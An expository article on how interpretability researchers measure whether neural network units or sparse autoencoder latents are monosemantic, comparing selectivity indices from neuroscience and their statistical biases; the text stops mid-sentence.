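# Measuring monosemanticity with lessons from neuronal selectivity indices

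## Background: units, concepts and what "monosemantic" means

Interpretability research in machine learning tries to explain a neural network's outputs by what happens inside it. Most explanations start with the network's components. A researcher picks one, works out which inputs activate it, and gives it a label. Researchers call a component monosemantic if it stands for one concept and polysemantic if it stands for several unrelated ones. The difference matters for safety because people act on the labels. Someone who monitors a component labelled "deception" for signs of trouble needs to know whether detective stories or Korean text also activate it.

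Neuroscientists faced the same problem much earlier. When a cell in the visual system responds to a photograph of a face, the experimenter has to find out whether it responds to faces in general, to that particular face, or to anything round. Neuroscientists' selectivity scores apply to artificial networks with little change, as long as the terms keep the same meaning. Here, a unit is whatever the researcher scores, which can be one neuron of a brain or of an artificial network, or one latent of a sparse autoencoder (explained below). A concept is a property of inputs that a person can name and label, such as "butterfly".

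### Responses and the response table

In a brain recording, a unit's response is usually a count of spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. An electrode close to the cell picks them up. The experimenter shows a picture, counts the spikes in a fixed window of a few hundred milliseconds, and divides by the window's length to get a firing rate. The count varies from one showing to the next, so the experimenter repeats the picture and averages. Many experimenters also subtract the cell's rate before the picture appeared, so a response can be negative.

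In an artificial network, a neuron's response is its activation, a number the program computes as it runs. The neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function, often the rectifier or ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The activation has no trial-to-trial noise, and a researcher can read it for every neuron on millions of inputs. A language model computes a separate activation for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a single response to a whole text must summarize many activations, for example by taking their maximum or mean. The choice of summary can change a unit's score.

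The recorded numbers go into a response table, with one row per unit and one column per input or concept. Where the columns are concepts, each entry is the mean response over the test inputs that show the concept. Three invented units will serve as test cases for the measures:

| | Cat | Dog (or car) | Third concept | Fourth concept | Fifth concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
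| Unit 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unit 1 is the easy case. Unit 3 prefers cats by six to one, but its mean response is never zero, and its row doesn't show why. A mean of 1 for the third concept could come from a response of 1 to every image, which looks like harmless background activity. It could equally come from a response of 10 to one image in ten and 0 to the rest, which would point to a second, narrower trigger.

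Unit 2 is the hard one to classify. If the second column is "dog", a reasonable person would say that the unit stands for "pet" and is monosemantic, but if the column is renamed "car", the same unit is polysemantic. Renaming the column changes none of the fifteen numbers, so any score computed from them alone must be the same in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires information from outside the table, either a person's judgement that cats and dogs belong together or evidence about what the network does with the unit's response.

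### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a real neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether some subtle shape common to all three might explain this, they used feature visualization, a method that builds an image from scratch to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The resulting images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Neurons like this make a network hard to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations.

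Some neurons have several triggers that are related. InceptionV1, for example, detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately, and a later neuron responds to either. Olah and colleagues call such a neuron multifaceted and treat polysemantic neurons as the special case in which the facets are unrelated. Unit 2 is multifaceted under both sets of names but polysemantic only under the second.

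One explanation for why training would produce a cat-and-car neuron is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. A layer has as many dimensions as neurons, and a direction is a weighted combination of those neurons. Olah and colleagues saw what looks like superposition in progress in InceptionV1. In one layer, a neuron detects cars from windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, no neuron is devoted to cars, and the car signal is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear together.

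Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked out when a network benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction, but with some interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too. Interference does less harm when features are sparse (rarely active), because two of them are then seldom active at once and a rectifier can remove the small residue.

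In their smallest demonstration, a model compresses five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the trained model represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength has a component of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 along each neighbour's direction and −0.81 along each of the two far ones. If one of the five lies along the first axis, recording only that coordinate and rectifying it would give the row (1, 0.31, 0.31, 0, 0). This row shows a strong preference for one feature and weak responses to two others, which is fairly similar to unit 3.

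"Feature" is hard to define, and Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. A feature could be any function of the input, but that would include arbitrary combinations such as "cat plus car". It could be any property that people understand, but that would exclude a chemical regularity that a protein-folding network has found and no chemist has yet described. They lean towards the third definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they have some reservations about its circularity. Features in this sense depend on the network, so they need not match the concepts used by the person who labels the columns.

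Superposition is one hypothesis about why a unit is observed to be polysemantic, but neurons can also become polysemantic without it. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained language models so that very few neurons were active at a time, in the extreme case only one, which rules superposition out. The neurons were still polysemantic. This can happen because a neuron with two meanings can give a lower loss than a neuron with one. Suppose a model has one on/off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features A, B, C and D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training lowers the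 loss, so it favours the second neuron.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features lie along directions that do not match single neurons, a researcher can try to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network trained for this on the activations of the first. For an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ it computes a list of latents and then rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

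The first formula, the encoder, computes how active latent $i$ is, and the vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Training minimises the squared error between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ plus a penalty on the total activity of the latents, so that the autoencoder reconstructs each input from a few active latents. There are usually many more latents than neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model.

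One neuron in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Among the latents, by contrast, they found one for Arabic script, another for DNA sequences and another for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. No neuron matched the Arabic latent; the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. They claim only that latents are more monosemantic than neurons, and suspect that some polysemanticity remains at low activations.

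That caution has held up. The training objective contains a term for accurate rebuilding and a term for sparsity, and none for having one meaning. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, report that autoencoders which rebuild their input accurately from few latents often fail to be monosemantic. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, compared neurons with the latents of published autoencoders on two scales. One, fidelity, is how well the units rebuild the activations; neurons do well on it almost by construction. The other, stability, measures how far the units' directions remain distinguishable when several are active together. Its core is the condition

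$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K-1},$$

where $\mu$ is the largest overlap between any two directions and $K$ is the number active at once. With ten active units, no two directions may overlap by more than 1/19, or about 0.05. Neurons scored low on stability, and published latents scored higher but gave up fidelity. Hu and colleagues then trained autoencoders whose latents switch on only beyond a learned threshold, positive or negative, and these had the best averages on both scales in all eight combinations of model and dataset. More stable latents also had clearer meanings. Stability is a precondition, though, and a geometric one: two directions can be perfectly distinguishable while each of them mixes cats with cars.

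### Five criteria behind one word

So far "stands for one concept" has passed as if its sense were obvious. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that researchers have been using at least five different tests for it. A unit may count as monosemantic because it fires on a coherent set of inputs, because it reliably detects a particular concept, because a short description in ordinary language covers its behaviour, because it plays a single causal role in the model's computation, or because nobody can split it into smaller components. The same unit can pass one test and fail another, as unit 2 shows:

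| Criterion | Unit 2, with cat and dog | Unit 2, with cat and car |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent inputs | Yes: pets | No |
| Reliable detection | Of "pet", yes; of "cat", no | Of "cat", no; of "car", no |
| Short description | "Pets" | "Cats or cars": short, but a list |
| Single causal role | Unknown from the table | Unknown from the table |
| No useful further splitting | Unknown from the table | Unknown from the table |

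The paper argues that these criteria are of three kinds, and that much of the disagreement about monosemanticity disappears once the kinds are distinguished. Some criteria are evidence that a unit is monosemantic but don't settle it. Others describe properties that make a unit easy for people to understand, which is desirable but separate from monosemanticity. Only two are constitutive, meaning that they define monosemanticity. The unit must correspond to exactly one variable that causally affects what the model computes, and breaking the unit into smaller parts must explain nothing more at the researcher's chosen level of detail.

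Coherent inputs are weak evidence that a unit is monosemantic, because researchers only ever see some of its inputs. Olah and colleagues gave seven lines of evidence that certain InceptionV1 neurons detect curves, but still allowed that a rare second trigger might exist. An autoencoder also learns from activations alone, so a latent with coherent inputs could in principle reflect a regularity of the training text that the model never uses. Bricken and colleagues therefore checked how removing a latent's activity changed the model's predictions. Requiring a short description, on the other hand, could exclude units that are monosemantic. The unknown chemical regularity in the protein-folding network could be a single variable with a single function, yet have no short description because nobody has a word for it.

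The strict definition is hard to apply, however. To show that a unit maps onto one causal variable, a researcher needs some account of the model's computation, and finding units was supposed to be the first step towards that account. A looser definition doesn't require one. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, call a latent monosemantic if it activates on a single coherent concept rather than on several unrelated patterns, judged against a set of concepts fixed beforehand at a stated level of detail. Nobody has the full list of concepts for real language models, so they instead test whether a proposed description of the latent predicts its activity on new inputs. They state that the result depends on the level of detail, the test inputs, and the models that write and judge the description.

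Used this way, "monosemantic" is a comparative term, as it was in the 2023 phrase "more monosemantic than the neurons". That is enough for choosing between two autoencoders, or for a claim such as "this unit is active on Arabic text and on little else". It is not enough to claim that the model uses the unit to recognise Arabic, which requires an intervention on the unit. Most of the measures that interpretability researchers and neuroscientists compute are based on response tables, so they can test only the claim about activity.

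### How finely to divide the concepts

Both the strict and the loose definition include a clause about the level of detail, which can determine whether a unit counts as monosemantic. If we merge the columns "cat" and "dog" into one column "pet", unit 2's row becomes (10, 0, 0, 0), with a single nonzero entry like unit 1's. Splitting the "cat" column can also change how we label unit 1. If half of the cat pictures show tabbies and half show Siamese cats, unit 1's mean of 10 could come from 10 for each, or from 20 for tabbies and 0 for Siamese. In the second case, the label "cat" is too broad.

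This comes up in practice with autoencoders, because the researcher chooses the number of latents. In the experiments of Bricken and colleagues, an autoencoder with 512 latents had one for base64 text. With 4,096 latents there were three: one responded mostly to letters, another mostly to digits, and the third to base64 strings that encode readable text. With 16,384 there were many more. The original latent was monosemantic as a detector of base64, but not for someone who wants to know how the model predicts the character after a digit, because it grouped together cases the model treats differently.

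Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an ideal set of features lies behind such families, and that a larger autoencoder comes closer to it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* and found reason to doubt it. They used a series of autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on the language model GPT-2 Small, and moved latents one at a time from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some of the added latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had missed some information. Others made it worse because they duplicated what was already there. Some of these duplicates resembled several of the smaller autoencoder's latents at once, as if they were combinations of them.

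The sparsity penalty explains how latents for combinations of concepts arise. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, but a blue square then activates two of them, "blue" and "square". An autoencoder with room for nine latents can give each coloured shape its own, so that only one is active at a time, which is sparser. Each of the nine has a clear description and would pass a test of whether its inputs are coherent, but they obscure the fact that the model handles colour and shape separately. When Leask and colleagues trained a further autoencoder on the directions of an existing one, a latent for "Einstein" decomposed into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They recommend trying several autoencoder sizes and keeping the one that suits the task.

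Zhang and Wang argue that if a layer has some appropriate number of concepts, an autoencoder with fewer latents than that must either leave concepts out or use some latents for more than one. If it has more, some latents will be dead or will duplicate others. Nobody knows the appropriate number, and the evidence on human concepts does not suggest that latents match them neatly. Hu and colleagues compared their latents with HowNet, a database in which experts have broken word meanings down into elementary components. A small share of latents matched a component outright, but more often a component corresponded to several latents in different layers. A search for a single "deception" unit could therefore fail in a model that represents deception well, because the representation is spread over units that are each about something narrower.

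A monosemanticity score is always relative to a list of concepts, so a score reported without its list is incomplete. Researchers should also choose the list before they see the units' responses. Otherwise, it is too easy to find a concept such as "pet" that makes a unit responding to both cats and dogs look monosemantic.

### Grandmother cells and distributed codes

Neuroscientists had argued over a version of this since the 1960s. A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical neuron that responds to one's grandmother, in any dress and from any angle, and to nothing else. The neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin made the phrase popular around 1969 with a comic story for students, and AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, now uses "grandmother neuron" for a monosemantic unit in an artificial network. Such cells would be easy to read, since a later stage of the brain would need input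 from only one. But the death of a single cell would wipe out the concept, and every new acquaintance would require a spare cell. In a distributed code, a concept is a pattern of activity over many cells, each of which takes part in many patterns. This allows far more concepts, since $n$ on/off cells can label only $n$ things at one cell each but have $2^n$ patterns among them. Many positions lie in between, with a handful of cells per concept. The debate revived when recordings in human patients found cells that respond to one particular person across very different pictures. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), a group drawn from both fields, list grandmother neurons among the problems that neuroscience shares with interpretability, along with polysemanticity and its closest biological counterpart, "mixed selectivity", in which one cell responds to several variables. They add that neuroscientists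 have found the response profiles of single neurons often insufficient for understanding how a system computes. In a response table, grandmother cells would leave one large entry in each row and column, while a fully distributed code would leave many.

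## Selectivity indices: the preferred concept against the rest

A selectivity index turns one row of the response table into one number by comparing the unit's response to its preferred concept with its responses to the other concepts. The indices differ in how they treat the other concepts and in whether they account for variation in the responses within a concept.

### The contrast index

Many cells in the visual cortex respond more strongly to a pattern drifting in one direction than to the same pattern drifting the opposite way. To measure this, an experimenter shows stripes drifting in, say, eight directions, takes the direction with the largest mean response as the preferred one, and compares it with the opposite or "null" direction:

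$$\mathrm{DSI} = \frac{R_{\text{pref}} - R_{\text{null}}}{R_{\text{pref}} + R_{\text{null}}}.$$

This direction selectivity index (DSI) is 0 if the two responses are equal and 1 if the cell does not respond to the null direction. The division removes the effect of the cell's overall firing rate, so a cell that fires 20 spikes per second in the preferred direction and 10 in the null direction scores 1/3, and so does a cell that fires 2 and 1. Some physiologists divide by the preferred response alone, which gives both cells 1/2. In *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014) advise readers to check which formula a paper uses before comparing its numbers with another paper's.

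The same formula works for any two conditions, and the index can be negative if the researcher fixes them in advance. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports recordings from face patches, regions of the macaque brain where most cells prefer faces. For faces against other images, the recording sites averaged 0.63 in one monkey and 0.64 in another, which corresponds to a response about four and a half times as strong to faces as to the other images. For bodies against objects, the first monkey's sites averaged −0.54, so they preferred objects. In *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties*, researchers used 50 faces and 50 objects to compute the face index for units in image-processing networks. They called a unit face-selective if it scored above 1/3, meaning it responded more than twice as strongly to faces as to objects.

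### From two conditions to many concepts

A response table usually has more than two columns. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted the contrast index to image classifiers by comparing the class with the highest mean response, $\mu_{\max}$, with the mean over all the other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$:

$$\text{class selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}.$$

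Later papers also call this index CCMAS, for class-conditional mean activity selectivity. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, use a simpler ratio, the largest response divided by the sum of all responses:

$$r_i = \frac{\max_j a_{ij}}{\sum_j \max(a_{ij},\, 0) + \delta}.$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ when only feature $j$ is present, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The three invented units score as follows:

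| | Responses | Class index | Jermyn's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 10, 10, 0, 0, 0 | (10 − 2.5) / (10 + 2.5) = 0.60 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| Unit 3 | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | (6 − 1) / (6 + 1) = 0.71 | 6/10 = 0.60 |

Both measures put the units in the same order, but only because the table is small. With many concepts, a second strong trigger barely lowers the class index, while weak background activity lowers Jermyn's ratio sharply. Suppose the table has $K$ columns, and unit 2 still responds at 10 to two of them and at 0 to the rest. Its ratio stays at 0.50, but its class index is $(K-2)/K$, which is 0.60 for five concepts and 0.998 for a thousand. A cat-and-car unit in a classifier with a thousand classes would therefore look almost perfectly selective, because the second trigger is averaged over the other 999 classes. If unit 3 responds at 6 to cats and at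 1 to everything else, its class index is 0.71 for any $K$, but its ratio is $6/(K+5)$, which falls to 0.006 for a thousand concepts. A comparison of selectivity measures in AlexNet, a classifier with a thousand classes, found that the class index gives misleadingly high estimates.

Jermyn and colleagues could use such a strict ratio because they built the inputs themselves and knew every feature. They generally counted a neuron as monosemantic if its ratio exceeded 0.999, though they call the exact threshold arbitrary. Their models had to recover 512 sparse features from a 64-dimensional compressed version. Models with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss at different learning rates but ended up with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 features had one such neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and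 0.999. In this setting, at least, a model's performance does not indicate how monosemantic its neurons are. Nobody can compute the ratio this way for a real language model, because the full list of its features is unknown.

The name "class selectivity index" is also ambiguous. *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) uses it for $(N-M)/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the number of top-activating images for the neuron and $M$ is the smallest number of classes that accounts for a set share of their activation. If unit 2's top 100 images were half cats and half cars, and both classes were needed to reach the set share, this index would be 98/99, or about 0.99.

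### Using the spread of responses

A difference of means doesn't measure how much the responses vary within each concept. Unit 3's mean response to the other concepts is 1, and its class index is 0.71 whether that mean comes from steady background activity or from a second, narrower trigger.

Physiologists deal with this by dividing the difference in means by the standard deviation instead of by the sum. The result is called d-prime:

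$$d' = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)}}.$$

Suppose unit 3's responses to cats have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. If its responses to everything else have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, then $d'$ is 3.2. If those other responses are instead 10 for one image in ten and 0 for the rest, their mean is still 1, but their standard deviation is 3 and $d'$ drops to 2.0. The drop is a useful warning, but it does not show that one non-cat image in ten produces a stronger response than most cats do. The researcher has to look at the whole distribution to see that.

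*Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* reports $d'$ values for face selectivity in macaques. The researchers showed monkeys 700 photographs and compared responses to images with prominent faces with responses to images without faces or animals. In four monkeys with electrodes in face patches, the mean $d'$ ranged from 1.46 to 3.71. In a fifth, with electrodes in the primary visual cortex, it was 0.15. If responses follow a normal distribution, a unit with a $d'$ of 1.46 responds more to a random face image than to a random one from the other group about 85% of the time. This rises to over 99% at a $d'$ of 3.71 and falls to 54% at 0.15.

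Contrast indices and $d'$ can give conflicting results. *Auditory processing in the zebra finch midbrain* notes that the selectivity index does not account for variability, while $d'$ does not show how strong the responses are. A unit that responds at 101 to cats and at 100 to everything else, with a standard deviation of 0.1, has a $d'$ of 10 and a contrast index of 0.005. Sufficiently precise readings of this unit would detect cats very well, but few people would call it a cat unit. Some papers therefore report both measures, as *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* does for face cells.

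Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, extended the comparison to whole distributions and to any number of concepts. For each unit they estimate the distribution $f_i$ of its activations on inputs with concept $i$, and average the $k$ distributions into a mixture $M$. The score is

$$D_{JS} = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}},$$

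where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The numerator is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. In bits, it is the amount of information that one activation gives about which concept was present, if all $k$ concepts are equally common. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

Although Fereidouni and colleagues present the score as a measure of monosemanticity, it rewards something different from the indices above. A fourth invented unit, which responds at a different level to each concept, makes this clear. Assume that every image of a concept gives nearly the same response:

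| | Responses | Class index | Jermyn's ratio | Jensen-Shannon score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Unit 2 | 10, 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Unit 3 | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Unit 4 | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

Unit 4 gets the top score because its response identifies all five concepts. Unit 2 scores higher than unit 1 because splitting five concepts into two and three is more informative than splitting them into one and four. To avoid penalising units like unit 1, Fereidouni and colleagues set the score to 1 whenever all of a unit's activations belong to a single concept, a rule that does not apply to unit 2.

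### Autoencoder latents against neurons

Fereidouni and colleagues used the score to test whether sparse autoencoder latents are more monosemantic than the neurons of the base model. They studied Gemma-2-2B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with published autoencoders for each. The concepts were the labels of five datasets: parts of speech (4 labels), news topics (4), emotions (6), named entity types (7) and encyclopedia entry categories (14).

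They began with a cruder measure. For each concept they took the 80 units with the highest mean activation and asked what share of these units was common to all the concepts. For parts of speech, the share was about 38% among Gemma's neurons and 18% among the latents of an autoencoder with roughly 16,000 latents. But a unit that is active for two concepts may be active at clearly different levels, and a count of shared units cannot register the difference. That was their reason for the distribution-based score, which they averaged over all the units in a layer:

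| | Parts of speech | News | Emotions | Encyclopedia | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma neurons | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| Gemma, 16,000 latents | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| Gemma, 65,000 latents | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |
| DeepSeek neurons | 0.367 | 0.366 | 0.291 | 0.436 | 0.325 |
| DeepSeek latents | 0.597 | 0.698 | 0.643 | 0.718 | 0.698 |

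The latents scored higher in every comparison. Between autoencoders of equal size, the one with fewer latents active at a time scored higher. With 16,000 latents, for example, the score for parts of speech was 0.539 when about 116 were active and 0.425 when about 285 were.

The direction of the result is consistent, but its size is hard to interpret. Fereidouni and colleagues point out that the base model's neurons are active on every input, so the rule that scores single-concept units as 1 can raise the average for latents but never for neurons. A latent that fires on only one test input would get a perfect score unless rarely active latents are filtered out first. The labels are also coarse. When they cover only four news topics, a latent that responds only to football and chess counts as a pure "sports" unit.

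### Picking the winner on the same data

The best-known bias of selectivity indices comes from using the same responses to find the preferred concept and to score it. Some concept always has the largest mean response, even if the differences between concepts are pure noise.

Mazurek and colleagues demonstrated the effect with simulated cells whose true selectivity they knew. The orientation index they used compares the response to a bar at the preferred angle with the response to a bar at right angles to it. One simulated cell with no orientation preference scored 0.58 after ten noisy trials per direction, because the angle where noise raised the response most was taken as the preferred one. In a larger simulation, cells with a true index of 0 had measured values from slightly below 0 to almost 0.5. They also found that a measured value of 0.5 could come from a true value anywhere between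 about 0.1 and 0.8.

Real recordings have the same problem. Mesa, Waters and de Vries (2021), in *The Effect of Inclusion Criteria on the Functional Properties*, analysed 16,923 neurons from mouse visual cortex, with 15 presentations of each stimulus. The neurons with the least reliable responses often had a direction index of about 1. A small response on one trial in one direction is enough to produce this value if the neuron doesn't respond to the opposite direction.

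Mesa and colleagues then repeated the analysis with cross-validation. They chose the preferred direction from a random half of the trials, computed the index from the other half, and averaged over 50 such splits. The unreliable neurons now scored much lower. The same remedy applies directly to artificial networks, where one can choose the preferred concept on one set of inputs and compute the index on another.

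Artificial neurons have no trial-to-trial noise, but researchers test them on a limited sample of inputs, and many autoencoder latents are active on only a few. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) scores latents by "class purity", the share of a latent's activating samples that belong to its most frequent class. Because the same samples determine both the class and the score, a latent that is active on one image has a purity of 1, whatever the image shows. The average includes every latent that is active at least once. If a latent fires at random on two images from ten equally common classes, the images share a class one time in ten, giving a purity of 1, and otherwise the purity is 0.5. The expected score is 0.55, although each class would make up only a tenth of the latent's activating images in the long run.

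A shuffle test can also show how much of a score comes from chance. *Convergent evolution of face spaces across human face-selective neuronal groups* recorded from electrodes in human patients and computed $d'$ between the faces with the strongest and weakest responses. Choosing the two extremes guarantees a positive value, so the study shuffled the trial labels 1,000 times, recomputed the index each time, and reported how often the shuffled data gave a higher value than the real data. This comparison is fair because the shuffled values contain the same selection bias.

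For orientation, Mazurek and colleagues recommend an index that does not depend on picking a winner. It treats the response to each angle as an arrow, adds the arrows, and divides the length of the sum by the total response:

$$L = \left|\frac{\sum_k R(\theta_k)\,e^{2i\theta_k}}{\sum_k R(\theta_k)}\right|.$$

In an untuned cell the arrows mostly cancel, so $L$ stays near 0. $L$ also needs less data than the ordinary index. Under the noisier of two noise models, detecting a rise in average orientation selectivity from 0.5 to 0.6 took 43 cells per group with $L$ and 100 with the ordinary index. But $L$ only works for concepts that lie on a circle, and "cat", "dog" and "car" do not.

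### Few trials, and the choice of units

More data reduces the bias. According to Mazurek and colleagues, a decent estimate of direction selectivity needs at least eight trials in each of eight directions, or four in each of sixteen. When Mesa and colleagues increased the number of trials from 4 to 14, average selectivity fell slightly, even with cross-validation.

Researchers also have to decide which units to include. Mesa and colleagues took the criteria that five published studies had used to select responsive neurons and applied each to their own dataset. The strictest criterion admitted 6% of the neurons and the loosest admitted 95%. Including more of the unreliable neurons raised the average direction index, and even with cross-validation the average still depended on which neurons were included. Similarly, an average over autoencoder latents depends on how often a latent must be active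 to be included.

*Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* resampled its trials 10,000 times to get a 95% confidence interval for each contrast index, and dropped any index whose interval was wider than 0.66 or whose total response was close to zero. It also matched the number of trials between conditions, because a mean over fewer trials is noisier. Tzvetanov (2016), commenting on the paper by Mazurek and colleagues, recommends that physiologists report the tuning characteristics themselves before any summary index. For an artificial unit, that would mean publishing its whole row of the response table.

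### Negative responses and baselines

The contrast index stays between −1 and 1 only if both responses are at least zero, which baseline subtraction does not guarantee. Responses of 5 and −1 give (5 + 1)/(5 − 1) = 1.5, and responses of 1 and −0.9 give 19. *Cooperative thalamocortical circuit mechanism for sensory prediction errors* cuts off values above 1 or below −1. It also uses the difference divided by the pooled standard deviation, which it reports is more reliable for noisy signals. *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* sets the index to 1 if a unit's response is positive for faces and negative for houses. It also requires a significant difference between the two sets of responses before calling a unit selective.

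The formulas for artificial networks contain similar fixes. Jermyn's ratio ignores negative activations in the sum, and Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, add $10^{-7}$ to the denominator of the class index so that a unit that never responds scores 0. Neither fix prevents a unit with responses of 0.001 and 0 from getting an almost perfect score.

Subtracting a baseline can matter more than the choice of index. If unit 3's steady response of 1 is background activity, subtracting it leaves (5, 0, 0, 0, 0), and both the class index and Jermyn's ratio rise to 1. If the 1 is an average that includes responses to a second trigger, subtracting it removes the only trace of that trigger from the table. A researcher should therefore measure the baseline separately, for example with a blank image, rather than infer it from the row.

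### Units that carry a little about everything

A unit with a low class index can still carry a lot of information. Unit 4 scores only 0.33, yet its response identifies all five concepts. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's response reduces uncertainty about the class.

Class selectivity and mutual information can move in opposite directions. Morcos and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without batch normalization, a standard technique that rescales activations during training. Units in the networks with batch normalization had lower class selectivity but higher mutual information. Someone who used only the class selectivity index would have concluded that these units carried less information about the classes. Morcos and colleagues also found that a unit's selectivity was a poor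 predictor of how much ablating it reduced the network's performance.

For safety claims, a high index for "deception", computed on held-out inputs, is some evidence that a unit responds more strongly to deceptive text than to examples of the other concepts on the list. Low indices across all units are much weaker evidence that the model doesn't represent deception, because many units could each carry a little of the information.

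### Neurons that recur across models

All of these indices require a list of concepts. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, searched for interpretable neurons without one by looking for neurons that recur in independently trained models. They ran the same inputs through two models and correlated the activations of every neuron in one with those of every neuron in the other. Two neurons counted as a pair of "Rosetta neurons" if each was the other's best match. The inputs were about 10 million tokens of text for language models and 50,000 generated images for vision models.

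Across models with roughly 80 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of Rosetta neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons has three to five times as many Rosetta neurons, so they make up a smaller share of the total. Untrained networks produced few matches and showed no such trend.

Dravid and colleagues also report that Rosetta neurons become more selective as models grow. Instead of using a contrast index, they compared each neuron's output weights in language models with the direction that represents each token in the vocabulary, and computed the excess kurtosis of these similarities. Excess kurtosis is 0 for a normal distribution and large if a few values lie far from the rest, so a high value means that the neuron mainly affects a few tokens. The mean rose with model size for Rosetta neurons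 and stayed near zero for the others. This measures how selectively a neuron affects the output, not how selectively it responds to inputs. It also cannot distinguish a neuron that promotes "cat" and "kitten" from one that promotes "cat" and "car".

In vision models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated a neuron most and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. As the models got larger, the share of neurons judged monosemantic rose among Rosetta neurons and fell among the others. To check these judgments, they had GPT-5.4 predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron, and it was right 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The share judged monosemantic fell as they showed GPT-5.4 more images, but the gap between the two groups remained.

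Their explanation is that features compete for a limited number of neurons. Let $w_r \propto r^{-\beta}$ be the importance of the $r$-th most important feature, with $\beta > 1$, and let $s_r$ be how cleanly one neuron isolates it from the others. The network maximises

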